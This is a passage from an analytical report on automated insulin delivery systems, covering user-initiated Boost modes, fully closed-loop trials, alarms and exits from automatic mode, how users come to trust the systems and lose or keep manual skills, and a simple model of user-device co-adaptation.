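The current Cambridge system, a phone app called CamAPS FX, has an official way to pass on such information. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) describes two modes that the user can start for a chosen period. Boost increases the algorithm's insulin delivery by about 35%. Ease-off raises the glucose target, reduces insulin delivery, and stops it completely if glucose falls below 7.0 mmol/L.

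Unlike a manual correction, Boost lets the algorithm keep responding to glucose. If the algorithm would otherwise give 1 unit over the next hour, Boost raises this to about 1.35, but if glucose is falling and it would give only 0.2 units, the increase is only to 0.27. Boost ends automatically once glucose reaches the target, even if the user set it for longer.

In the stacking example, the system had given 1.8 units and had 1.2 still to give. Increasing the 1.2 units by 35% would bring the total to about 3.4 and take glucose to 5.3 mmol/L, compared with 2.5 after the manual dose, so the user's impatience would have done little harm. Similarly, the bionic hand built by Trout and colleagues rescales the user's commands around the point of contact. In both designs, the user and the machine adjust the same action without having to cancel each other's contribution.

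To check whether Boost was safe, Ware and colleagues went back to eight weeks of data from four trials of home use. They compared days on which a person used Boost for at least 30 minutes with days on which the same person didn't use it. The analysis covered 76 people aged 1 to 80 who had at least ten days of each kind.

| | Boost days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 1,785 | 2,148 |
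| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 3.18% | 3.28% |
| Time below 3.0 mmol/L | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| Time in range | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| Time above 16.7 mmol/L | 2.37% | 0.98% |

Neither difference in low glucose was significant. Boost probably didn't cause the lower time in range on Boost days. People presumably turned it on because their glucose was already high, although nobody recorded their reasons.

The same explanation weakens the evidence for safety. If glucose was already higher on Boost days, one might have expected fewer lows than usual, so an equal number could mean that Boost caused a few. The comparison also stopped at midnight, so a low at 2 a.m. after a late-evening Boost counted toward the next day. Ware and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated delayed lows and that their method can't show whether Boost works. They also didn't compare Boost with manual corrections. The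 claim that Boost is safer than manual corrections therefore rests on its design, which is a good argument but still needs to be tested in a trial. The study provides no safety data for Ease-off.

The analysis excluded people who rarely used Boost, so the results apply mainly to regular users. On days when these users used Boost, they typically used it for a little under two hours.

### Fully closed systems in late 2026

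A fully closed system has to cover meals without a bolus from the user. This is difficult mostly because glucose rises quickly after a meal and injected insulin works slowly, so a system that waits for the rise is already late. Isaacs (*Diabetes Dialogue*, October 2026) still described automated systems as relying on users to announce meals and exercise.

Isaacs discusses a new framework from the charity Breakthrough T1D that sets out what a fully closed system for type 1 diabetes should achieve without compulsory announcements from the user. Its glucose range, 3.9 to 7.8 mmol/L, is tighter than usual. The lowest class of system must keep users in that range more than 50% of the time, roughly equivalent to 70% in the usual range, and the higher classes must do so more than 70% and more than 90% of the time. In every class, users must spend less than 1% of the time below 3.0 mmol/L. Trials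 must also show that the system reduces distress and improves quality of life among people who start with poor scores, which stops a developer from qualifying on glucose figures from a few highly motivated volunteers.

When a user doesn't announce a meal, MiniMed's Vivera algorithm uses glucose readings to estimate how much carbohydrate insulin has not yet covered. According to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a conference report, it then predicts glucose over the next four hours and gives the largest dose that keeps the prediction above the target.

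Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, summarizes a first trial in 24 adults, who used Vivera in three ways for three weeks each. Time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they could choose. They spent about two hours less in range each day when they announced no meals than when they announced every meal, and choosing when to announce recovered about 40 minutes of that. Time below 3.0 mmol/L stayed at 0.2 to 0.3% in all three conditions.

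The result without announcements would roughly meet the framework's lowest class if judged on glucose alone. But these adults already had well-controlled diabetes, and the trial didn't measure how burdensome they found each way of using the system. Close Concerns also reports results from 13 children and adolescents, whose time in range without announcements was 65%. Larger trials of Vivera are still to come.

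AIDANET, a system from the University of Virginia, uses a neural network to help with dosing. In a trial described by Close Concerns, 34 people used it for a week without meal boluses, and their average glucose was at most marginally worse than in a week with their usual hybrid system. A meal bolus becomes an optional override in a system like this, though Marc Breton, who presented the results, said that people who chose to announce meals would generally still do better after eating.

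Other companies are moving toward the same point in stages. Medical Device Developments reports that Insulet's trial of its Omnipod 6 ended with a "bolus-optional" phase, in which participants aimed for no more than three mealtime boluses a day. For type 2 diabetes, Insulet has begun a pivotal trial of a system that needs no mealtime input. *Insulet begins patient enrolment for EVOLVE trial* (Debbarma, 2026) reports that the trial will include up to 350 adults and that the company expects to launch the system in 2028. MedTech Dive notes that low glucose and exercise are less of a concern in type 2 diabetes, which makes it an easier place to start.

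Users who tried full automation liked it. Interviewees in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults with Type 1 Diabetes* described it as being "on holiday from diabetes" and reported less worry around meals and better sleep. Questionnaires showed no significant change in their diabetes distress or their confidence about low glucose, but only 13 to 17 people completed them for each period, too few to detect a modest improvement.

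Exercise may be harder to automate than meals. Rayhan Lal, a Stanford doctor who has type 1 diabetes and has gone without meal boluses for several years, told the same conference that exercise remained the greatest challenge. Motion sensors detect exercise imperfectly and may get its intensity wrong, and aerobic and anaerobic exercise affect glucose differently. A user could tell the system about a planned run hours ahead, but even a perfect motion sensor could detect the run only after it had started, when insulin from the previous hour would still be working.

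## Alarms, returns to manual control and giving up automation

Either the user or the pump can switch off an insulin system's automation. The pump does so when its glucose readings may be wrong or insulin may not be getting through, then sounds an alarm and leaves the dosing to the user. These handovers can come at any hour, and people who stop using the automation often complain about them.

### How the pump hands back control

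The MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid system on the market, usually hands back control in two steps. First it enters a state called Safe Basal, in which it stops responding to the sensor and gives insulin at a constant rate based on past delivery. Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, a help page for the pump, lists the triggers and what the user has to do about each:

| Trigger | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
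| Minimum insulin delivery for 2½ hours | Measure glucose from a fingertip and enter it |
| Maximum insulin delivery for 4 hours | Measure glucose from a fingertip and enter it |
| Signs that the sensor is reading too low | Measure glucose from a fingertip and enter it |
| A fingertip reading that differs from the sensor's by 35% or more | Enter another reading, or recalibrate the sensor |
| No sensor data for more than 5 minutes | Nothing if the signal returns; otherwise restore it or recalibrate |

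If the pump has been delivering insulin at its maximum rate for four hours, the sensor could be reading too high, the tubing could be leaking, or the user could have eaten something they didn't enter. The pump can't distinguish between these causes, but the user can at least check the sensor with a fingerstick blood test.

If the problem lasts 90 minutes, the pump goes into manual mode. Some alarms, such as the one for blocked insulin flow, also end automatic mode, according to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*. The pump then follows the basal rate in the user's settings, which may be out of date if automation has been running for months. It suspends insulin when glucose is low only if the user turns that feature on in a separate menu. Someone who silences the alarm and goes back to sleep may therefore have less protection than before without knowing it.

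To resume Auto Mode, the user opens a status screen that shows what is missing, such as a calibration or a new fingertip reading. The reading has to be between 2.2 and 22.2 mmol/L (40 and 400 mg/dL), according to Medtronic's *Auto Mode Readiness quick reference*.

The newer MiniMed 780G keeps dosing automatically for longer than the 670G when sensor readings stop. MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature* gives the limit as four hours. If the sensor signal drops out at 2 a.m., the 670G switches to manual mode at about 3:30 and the 780G at about 6:00. The extra time is useful to someone who is asleep, but both pumps sound an alert after half an hour without a signal, and neither responds to glucose while the signal is missing. An unanswered alarm on the 780G changes from beeps to a siren after ten minutes, according to MiniMed's technical guide.

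### Exits in the MiniMed trial

Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, counted exits from automatic mode in a pivotal trial. For about 90 days, 157 people aged 14 to 75 used the algorithm later used in the MiniMed 780G. They spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and averaged 1.2 exits per person per week (1.6 for adolescents and 1.1 for adults).

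The most common causes of these exits were the user switching automation off (0.3 a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2). At least two in five exits therefore happened because the user hadn't done a maintenance task in time. The sensor described in Medtronic's *MiniMed™ 780G System User Guide* no longer requires calibration, which should prevent exits caused by missed calibrations.

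About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, which Carlson and colleagues define as midnight to 6 a.m. That is a quarter of the day, so exits were about as frequent at night as at other times. At that rate, a person would have a nighttime exit roughly every three weeks. Exits also seem to have been long. The 5.1% of time outside automatic mode comes to 8.6 hours a week, or about seven hours per exit if all of it followed exits.

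In the earlier trials of the 670G, the median time in automatic mode was 75.8% for adolescents and 88.0% for adults. Comparing separate trials is risky, but a randomized study called FLAIR gave both systems to the same 113 people, aged 14 to 29. Boughton and Hovorka (2021), in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, report that with the newer system these participants spent 86% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 75% with the 670G, and had fewer alerts and exits. Time in range was 67% with the newer system and 63% with the 670G, with no difference in time spent with low glucose.

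Better design therefore raised use by 11 percentage points. But use of the newer system was 9 points lower in FLAIR than in the trial by Carlson and colleagues, so who uses a system and under what conditions may matter nearly as much as design. Participants in the Carlson trial had agreed to wear the system throughout and take at least four fingertip readings a day, and just over half had used a hybrid system before.

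### Use in ordinary clinics

Children in ordinary care used automation less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) followed 71 young people, aged 12 on average, who started on the 670G at a hospital in Perth. Ten stopped using automatic mode, six of them in the first six months. Among the 52 with enough data to analyze, average time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six months.

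The differences between children also grew. The standard deviation rose from 21 to 34 percentage points, so by six months some were probably using automation nearly all the time and others hardly at all. Sensor wear fell only from 85% to 79%, so most of the decline in automation use happened while the children were still wearing the sensor. The figures don't show how much of the decline was by choice and how much came from exits that nobody had dealt with.

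Time in range rose from 59.8% before automation to 68.1% at four weeks, and most of that gain remained at six months, when it was 65.6%. Of the 38 families who answered a questionnaire, 32 said that glucose control had improved. Yet 12 named frequent exits from automation among the features they liked least, and 10 named alarms that disrupted sleep. Another 12 disliked that, with the 670G, they could no longer follow their child's glucose from a distance.

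American studies found similar problems. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that about half of a group of children and young adults were still using the 670G in automatic mode after six months, and that 30% had stopped altogether. Cari Berget, who led the pediatric research team, pointed to the "perceived high workload". The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that nearly one-fifth of first-time users in another study stopped, mainly because they struggled to meet the system's technical demands.

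In a larger study of 276 children and adults, people under 26 used automation 71% of the time on average, and their use declined over the year, according to the medical news site the limbic. Use held steady at 79% among those aged 26 to 49 and at 85% among those aged 60 or over.

As with prosthesis abandonment, the rates vary partly because researchers count different things over different periods. The rates also come from an old device, the 670G. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a 2026 study of a newer system, 4 of 80 children and adolescents stopped using the pump within six months. This result is encouraging, but the study didn't compare the system with the 670G, and some children may have kept the pump but used its automation less.

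### Who gets the most alarms

A survey of adults with type 1 diabetes found that more automation came with more interruptions. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, analyzed answers from 838 patients of a health system in Los Angeles. Of these, 244 used only a glucose sensor, 79 used a sensor and a pump in manual mode, and 515 used automated insulin delivery on at least five days a week.

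| | Sensor only | Sensor and manual pump | Automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 32% | 35% | 49% |
| Often or always find alarms disruptive | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| Often or always find alarms annoying | 29% | 37% | 40% |
| Often or always ignore alarms | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Often or always overcorrect lows | 26% | 33% | 34% |
| Often or always overcorrect highs | 20% | 13% | 17% |
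| Often or always find alarms helpful | 54% | 58% | 60% |

Automated systems add alarms of their own, for example when they switch modes or can't work out a safe dose. The same glucose reading can also set off alarms on the pump, a phone and a watch, and the user has to dismiss each one.

The figures on overcorrecting low glucose are worrying for a different reason. An automated system has usually cut insulin by the time glucose is low, so an alarm can prompt the user to eat more than they need.

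Only 18% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and people annoyed by alarms may have been more eager to answer. Everett and colleagues relied on what people reported and didn't check device records. Anyone who had given up automation because of the alarms but kept the pump would also count as a manual pump user, so the survey may understate how many alarms automation produces for people who try it.

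### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

Ignoring alarms sounds reckless, but when the danger is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm is usually false. The share of alarms that are real is

share = *p* × *D* / (*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *F*)

where *p* is how often the dangerous event occurs, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe readings that set off the alarm.

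In the trial by Carlson and colleagues, participants spent 0.5% of the time below 3.0 mmol/L, a dangerously low level. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm detects 90% of such readings and goes off at 2% of the others. Then

share = 0.005 × 0.9 / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.02) = 18%

In 10,000 readings, or about five weeks at one every five minutes, the alarm would sound correctly 45 times and falsely 199 times, and it would miss 5 low readings. A real pump would combine a run of low readings into one alarm, so the counts would be smaller and the share of false alarms might differ.

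Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of real alarms only to 20%, while halving the false-alarm rate would increase it to 31%. The system made people safer by preventing lows, but if its false-alarm rate stayed the same, a smaller share of its alarms were real and people had less reason to believe them. Before the trial turned on automatic corrections, participants spent 0.8% of the time below 3.0 mmol/L, and at that rate 27% of the alarms would have been real.

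Whether to respond to an alarm depends on how bad it would be to miss a real event. If 18% of alarms are real, waking up to check is worthwhile when ignoring a real alarm would, on average, be more than about 5.4 times as bad as the effort of checking. An alert about mildly high glucose that the pump is already correcting might fall below that threshold, and a user could sensibly sleep through it.

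An alarm for a serious low is different because more is at stake. The 780G's user guide lists seizure, coma and death among the risks of insulin delivery. Even if only one ignored low in a hundred led to a seizure, checking every alarm would prevent one seizure for about every 540 checks. Most people would probably find that worthwhile, though some might hesitate after a year of broken nights.

Alarms about a loss of automatic control can also be worth answering, since the pump may no longer be cutting insulin when glucose falls. The absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee that glucose is at a safe level, as Medtronic warns that low-glucose alerts set at or below 3.3 mmol/L may not sound.

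A well-calibrated user would therefore ignore some kinds of alarm and answer others. The survey can't show how many people do this, because it asked about ignoring alarms in general. Someone who sleeps through every high-glucose alert but gets up for every low-glucose one would give the same answer as someone who has muted all alarms.

### Three reasons for giving up

The rule for when to let a device act suggests three reasons why people give up automation. Supervising the device may take too much effort, or the device may do little better than they do themselves. They may also fear that it will fail, which means they believe that errors are frequent or have serious consequences. Only the fear of failure is clearly distrust, and it may be justified.

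Of the possible reasons for giving up automation, too much supervision has the strongest evidence. The 670G needed about four to six fingertip readings a day. Five of the families who answered the Perth questionnaire had given up automation, mainly because of alarms, disturbed sleep, workload and the effect on daily life. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, reports that in early studies, people whose average glucose was high to begin with used the automation less. They had the most to gain from it, so one would expect the opposite if people quit mainly because they saw too little benefit. In Perth, those who stopped and those who continued had similar glucose control at the start, but ten people are too few to settle the matter.

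Some people still give up automation because it benefits them too little. The 670G aimed for a fixed glucose level of 6.7 mmol/L, so it offered little to someone who could safely keep their glucose lower by hand. Disappointment also depends on what people expected. Five of the Perth families said that glucose had not improved as much as they had been led to believe it would, and some users in the review *Closed-loop systems* had expected the algorithm to learn faster. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, 25 children stopped using a glucose sensor that wasn't part of a closed-loop system. Seven cited too many alarms and five cited a lack of benefit, with some giving more than one reason.

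Fear of failure is the hardest to measure. Reviews list fears among the reasons for stopping, but they don't show how many people would have continued without those fears. Behavior alone doesn't reveal much either. Participants in the trial by Carlson and colleagues switched automation off about once every three weeks, but they may have done so because they were worried about a falling reading or just because they had planned a workout.

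A single event can also contribute to all three. A forced exit at 3 a.m. gives the user work to do, takes away hours of automatic control and suggests that the pump is unreliable. But each problem needs a different remedy. A sensor that needs no calibration reduces the work, and an adjustable target can increase the benefit, but neither does much for a parent who fears the pump will give their child too much insulin overnight. Clinics could learn more by asking people who stop whether they would go back to automation if it never woke them, since those who say yes probably don't distrust the pump's dosing.

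## How trust and skill change over months of use

People who keep using automated insulin delivery tend to watch it closely at first and then leave more to it. Interviews cover this change well for the first few months. Judging whether people eventually rely on the system too much requires evidence spanning years, and that evidence is mostly pump records, which show what users did but not why.

### The first weeks

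Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, interviewed ten adults, five adolescents and nine parents before they or their children started on a hybrid system, and again three months later. Beforehand, most expected to step back eventually, but they planned to check glucose often at first and to disconnect or override the system if they had doubts. One parent pointed out that it would be delivering "deadly insulin into my son, 24/7".

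Much as they had planned, they kept checking the system's graphs for several weeks, and checked less often once they had seen it make sensible decisions and respond to high and low glucose faster than they could. One adult checked about every five minutes during the first week.

Some parents, and people without a fixed routine, also needed to know how the algorithm worked. It learned from the previous few days, so it was slow to adjust when the school holidays began. One parent hadn't understood why their son's glucose kept going low on holiday and had tried to interfere. Once the parent knew the reason, they could work with the system and trust it more. The prosthesis users' accounts also suggested that an error damages trust less if the user can predict it.

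How quickly people trust a system seems to depend on how well they were doing without it. Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, interviewed 12 young people who had used a fully closed-loop system for eight weeks. Nearly all adjusted within a day to a couple of weeks, and quite a few trusted it straight away. In the trial they came from, the system kept glucose in range 45% of the time, which is poor by the usual standards but better than the 32% participants had managed with their own pumps.

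Nefs (2022), in *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, describes the same pattern in adults. People with poorly controlled diabetes adapted fairly easily, while those who had high standards and whose diabetes was already well controlled found it especially hard to hand control to the system. This fits the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people compare a machine's reliability with their own. Trusting even a mediocre system quickly can therefore be reasonable if the user would do worse alone.

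### Wanting to tell the system more

Only a minority of the people in the 2019 study left control to the system once they trusted it. One adult described seeing their glucose climb, remembering a cream cake or biscuit they hadn't entered, and taking the correction dose suggested by the pump's calculator. They then let the closed loop adjust for the extra insulin. The user was acting on information the system lacked, which differs from stacking doses out of impatience.

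Others wanted to tell the system about their plans. One wanted a button to mark a day as busy, so that the system would dose less harshly, or lazy, so that it would dose more. The same person could announce exercise but couldn't tell the system whether it was a walk or a hard workout.

Trusting the system did not make these users want to leave it alone. They trusted it to make good use of the information it had, but not to account for things it couldn't detect. Nefs reports that even experienced users have least confidence in how these systems handle exercise and meals, whose effects the sensor registers late. This is what Lee and See call functional specificity, and it looks like fairly good calibration.

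The sample probably exaggerates how much people want to be involved. The participants were educated, motivated trial volunteers with a 24-hour helpline, and nine of the 24 had previously taken part in a closed-loop trial or had a child who had. They might also have tired of collaborating after three months. In Lawton and colleagues' later interviews in Scotland, adults with 6 to 12 months' experience described needing help to take a more passive role.

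### Partners, parents and teachers

Other people besides the user often have to let the system act too. Hagan, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems*, interviewed 14 users and 12 partners of users from an NHS England pilot. All had lived with a hybrid system for at least six months, and the pilot had recruited people whose glucose was well above target.

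Partners also worried at first, including about how little they now had to do. One said "we kept thinking that we needed to intervene", but this changed when the couple left the system alone and saw how quickly it brought glucose under control. Both people's trust matters, because a partner who doesn't trust the pump may keep asking about readings or urging a correction, and a user who does trust it may give one to avoid an argument. Once partners trusted it, couples reported fewer arguments, and one woman said she felt "less like a parent, more like a wife".

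Trust can also spread to people who have seen little of the system's record. In the 2019 interviews, one parent said a teacher had become confident enough to take their daughter on a week-long school trip, and friends were now happy to babysit. The teacher and friends were presumably relying on the parents' judgment as much as on the system, so if the parents had trusted it too much, they would have too.

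The NHS interviews provide little evidence about people who never came to trust the system, because all the users interviewed had kept it. In the pilot, 8.8% of users had given it up, some because of distrust or anxiety. Only five of the partners lived with someone who was also interviewed, so in most cases there is no second account to compare.

### Seeing the data

Users in both studies said that seeing the system's results had helped them trust it. The five South African adolescents in Kruger, Deacon and colleagues' *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* (2024) said the same, but they did not all reach the same conclusion about the system. Charlotte, 16, at first pricked her finger to check the readings, and came to believe that the system had repeatedly proved "perfect". William, 17, decided that it wasn't perfect, because it sometimes failed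 to lower his glucose enough, and he gave an extra dose when that happened. William's view is better calibrated, since no current system is perfect.

The constant data could also be a burden. Isabella, 17, said that with injections she could almost forget she had diabetes, whereas the pump always showed her the data, which was useful but could be stressful. William found it frustrating to do exactly the same things on two days and see two different graphs.

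A graph is probably most useful in the first weeks, when the user is still finding out what the system can do. After that, checking it may add to the effort of monitoring while teaching the user little. Kruger and colleagues interviewed only people who were already doing well, so they can't show when the graph becomes less useful or whether trust improved anyone's control.

### Handing over meals

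*Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Lakshman, Hartnell et al., 2024) reports interviews with 11 adults who had used a fully closed-loop system for eight weeks. Several had worried a great deal about handing over control. One carried their old pump for the first couple of weeks in case they lost trust in the new system, but never needed it.

By the end, all 11 trusted the system, and they most often described feeling relieved. They could eat out without adding up what was on the plate. One person with a physically active job said it was comforting to "take my hands off the wheel a bit".

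Users didn't think the system handled every situation equally well. Some still had high glucose after meals, and one said they were high more often than not. But overnight control was good for everyone, and several minded the peaks less because they knew they would wake up in range. Two wanted to warn the system before a large or sugary meal. One of them also wanted to keep full automation for restaurant meals and evenings when they didn't feel like weighing their food.

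A few people ate differently once they no longer had to do calculations for their food. One adult gradually ate more junk food, and some of the adolescents whom Kadiyala and colleagues interviewed ate more unhealthy food even though they knew the risks. However, *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, a trial in which young people announced meals in a simpler way, found no significant change in diet. Its questionnaire asked how often people ate various foods and could easily have missed some extra snacking.

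### Four years of meal doses

The longest record of what users do comes from Royston, Ware and colleagues (2026), in *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*. They analyzed pump data from 48 people who joined a trial of the Cambridge hybrid system at ages 10 to 16, within three weeks of diagnosis. The figures below are averages or medians for three periods in the following four years.

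| | Months 0–3 | Months 18–21 | Months 42–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate entered per day | 236 g | 217 g | 184 g |
| Meal boluses per day | 5.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate | 0.6 units | 1.0 units | 1.3 units |
| Meal boluses as a share of all insulin | 58% | 41% | 34% |
| Time in range | 81% | 71% | 65% |

The amount of carbohydrate the participants entered fell by 22%, though growing teenagers probably eat more each year. Royston and colleagues conclude that the participants were missing some boluses and giving too little insulin with others, and that the algorithm later delivered part of the missing insulin. Glucose also rose more after the meals they did enter, by 3.3 mmol/L at the end compared with 2.7 at the start. Either they were underestimating the carbohydrate in those meals or their carbohydrate ratios no longer matched their needs.

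The timing doesn't fit over-reliance very well, although this looks like a case of users doing less as the system covers for them until their glucose suffers. Time in range had already dropped by ten points by months 18 to 21, when participants were still giving almost as many boluses as at the start. Over the next two years they gave about a third fewer boluses, but time in range dropped by only six more points.

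The early drop probably has more to do with the disease. People newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes still make some insulin but gradually lose this ability. The closed loop did not prevent this. According to the review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, participants using it were making no more of their own insulin after 12 months than those on standard treatment. Puberty also makes the body respond less to insulin. Both changes increase the dose needed for the same meal, and the dose per 10 grams did double.

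The falling share of insulin given as meal boluses is also weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. At the start, 15.1 units a day of meal insulin made up 58% of the total, which was therefore about 26 units. By the end, 22.0 units made up 34% of about 65. If the participants had still been entering 236 grams a day, their meal insulin would have been

22.0 × 236 / 184 = 28 units

or about 44% of the total. Entering less carbohydrate thus accounts for roughly 10 of the 24 percentage points. The rest must have other causes, such as a growing need for background insulin.

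The later fall in boluses is harder to explain by biology, but adolescents often miss meal doses without any automation. Researchers would need the same records from the participants on standard treatment, whom this analysis left out, to find out whether the closed loop made this worse. The closed-loop group still spent more time in range at 12 months, 64% compared with 54%. That 64% is lower than the 75% Royston and colleagues report for months 9 to 12, probably because they counted only days when automation ran at least half the time. Their data therefore describe people who kept using the system, not everyone who started.

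A shorter study avoids the problem of growth. In *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, the number of meals young users entered each day fell from 4.15 to 3.82 after they moved to stronger automatic settings. They may have been leaving more to the pump because it was doing more, or they may just have eaten less often.

### Days without any user doses

Some users of hybrid systems stop giving boluses for a week or more, and their glucose doesn't seem to get worse. In *What Happens When People Don't Bolus for Extended Periods of Time*, Polin analyzed data from 291,769 Control-IQ users. About one in ten had gone at least a week without a bolus, and 102 had gone six months. Their median time in range was 62% on days without boluses and 57 to 60% on days with them. Polin works for Tandem, which paid for the study.

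How often people bolus can't show that meal doses do no good. Polin points out that people may give more boluses because their glucose is already high, and may skip them on days when they eat little carbohydrate. The small trial of Vivera is a better guide because the same adults tried both announcing and not announcing their meals, and they did better when they announced them.

People who go a week without a bolus are also unusual. Even on days when they gave boluses, they spent less time in range than the average Control-IQ user in the study by Kovatchev and colleagues. If their own doses are late or inaccurate, the system may do about as well alone, with less work for them, so leaving meals to it could be sensible. Someone whose careful doses would keep them in range 80% of the time would be over-relying on the pump if they left meals to it believing it would do as well. They would not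 be over-relying if they knew how much time in range they would lose on a night off and thought the break was worth it. Pump data would not show which of these was true.

### Losing a habit or losing a skill

In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, doctors and nurses in England feared that users who relied on the system would lose basic skills they would need if it failed. *What Training, Support, and Resourcing Do Health Professionals Need* reports a similar concern among staff from the trial behind the four-year data. Because the system kept glucose steadier, users contacted the clinic less, and staff had fewer chances to teach them to adjust their own doses. Both studies recorded what clinicians expected, without testing users' skills.

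The closest thing to a test came when the trials of the fully closed system ended. Most of the 11 adults struggled to go back to counting carbohydrates and giving boluses. Almost all were managing again within a few days, but one still sometimes forgot a bolus several months later. The adolescents took between a few days and two weeks to readjust, and their glucose was often erratic during that time because they forgot to bolus.

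These people mainly lost the habit. They forgot to give the dose, but they don't seem to have forgotten how to work it out, and one who had counted carbohydrates for about 17 years said the skill came back quickly. Eight weeks is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The clinicians' worry is more plausible for someone who starts on automation at 11, soon after diagnosis, and uses it for ten years, because that person might have little manual skill to go back to.

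Researchers could check for a loss of skill in data they already have. Both trials assigned people at random to use the fully closed system either before or after a period on their usual pump. If automation had eroded their skills, those who used it first should have had worse glucose on the usual pump than those who used it second, especially in the first days. With 26 adults and 24 adolescents, the comparison would detect only a large effect. A more direct test would be to ask people to estimate the carbohydrate in a set of meals before they start automation and again each year.

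### When the pump or sensor fails

Lost skills would do the most harm when an insulin pump fails. Pump users don't usually take long-acting insulin, so if the tube under the skin blocks or comes out, they soon have no insulin working. They can then quickly develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, according to the British guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*. Manufacturers can typically replace a broken pump within 24 hours. Until then the user has to inject insulin, which requires a pen and a rough idea of the dose.

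*Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement from the European and American diabetes associations, accepts that automation would reduce how much users need to understand, but only if it always worked. Since it doesn't, the statement calls for users to have a back-up plan and to know, for example, how to test for the ketones that signal ketoacidosis.

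Many insulin pump users may not have a backup plan. Jones, Usala and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing insulin pump back‐up plans*, checked the records of 89 pump users at a clinic in St. Louis and found no documented plan for 47% of them. Only 33% had a written plan with doses, a prescription for longer-acting insulin and the supplies to inject it. Some users without a documented plan may still be able to manage, since they may have an insulin pen in the fridge and remember their old doses.

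There is less evidence on how people cope when a device fails. Some users in Hagan and colleagues' interviews found failures particularly difficult because they didn't understand what had gone wrong or how to fix it. The interviews don't show how often this happened, or whether people with more manual experience coped better.

Old settings may cause problems even for a user who does nothing wrong. Like the 670G, other closed-loop systems fall back on the stored basal rate when automation fails, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*. Control-IQ also uses that rate for everyday dosing, so a bad setting may show up. The Cambridge algorithm ignores it, so the rate can be years out of date without having any effect until automation stops.

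The error could be large. In the four-year data, subtracting all boluses from the estimated totals leaves about 11 units a day from the algorithm in the first three months and about 39 by the end. A pump that went back to a rate set soon after diagnosis would deliver little more than a quarter of the background insulin its user by then needed. Royston and colleagues don't report how often anyone updated these rates. Clinics could catch outdated rates by comparing the stored rate with the algorithm's recent doses at each visit.

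## When user and device adapt to each other

An old basal rate is risky because the user has changed since it was set. With a device that learns, the user's experience may instead be out of date because the device has changed. Researchers call it co-adaptation when user and device each change their behavior in response to the other.

Suppose a prosthetic hand fails in 10 of a user's first 200 grasps, or 5%. Its software then retrains, and the failure rate doubles to 10%. Over the next 50 grasps the hand fails five times. The overall failure rate is now 15 in 250, or 6%, so a user who relies on it will trust the hand too much. The user could count only the grasps since the retraining, but 50 are too few to be sure the rate has changed, because a hand that still failed 5% of the time would fail at least five times in 50 about one time in ten.

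Retraining can also mislead the user without changing the overall failure rate. Someone who knows that their prosthetic hand fails when the arm is raised can use the other hand for high shelves. If retraining fixes those grasps but causes failures close to the body, the user will trust the prosthetic hand too little for high shelves and too much for objects close to the body.

### A model of two learners

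A simple model shows how two learners can get in each other's way. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real device. Suppose a prosthetic wrist turns 10° too far. After each attempt the user corrects a fraction *a* of the remaining error and the device corrects a fraction *b*. Neither allows for the other's correction, so

next error = (1 − *a* − *b*) × error

| User corrects (*a*) | Device corrects (*b*) | Error over four attempts |
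|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 10°, 5°, 2.5°, 1.25° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 10°, −5°, 2.5°, −1.25° |
| 1 | 1 | 10°, −10°, 10°, −10° |

In the last row, either learner alone would have removed the error in one step. When both correct it at once, they overshoot by the full amount, so the error keeps the same size and changes sign at every step. If *a* and *b* add up to more than 2, the error grows.

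A user who has mastered a fixed device corrects the whole error (*a* = 1). If the device then starts correcting half the error itself (*b* = 0.5), the user's habit turns an error of 10° into −5°. The user may conclude that the device has got worse and correct even harder. It would be best to correct only half the error, but the user would have to know how much the device will correct. A device that learns slowly causes less trouble because the user's old habits stay nearly right.

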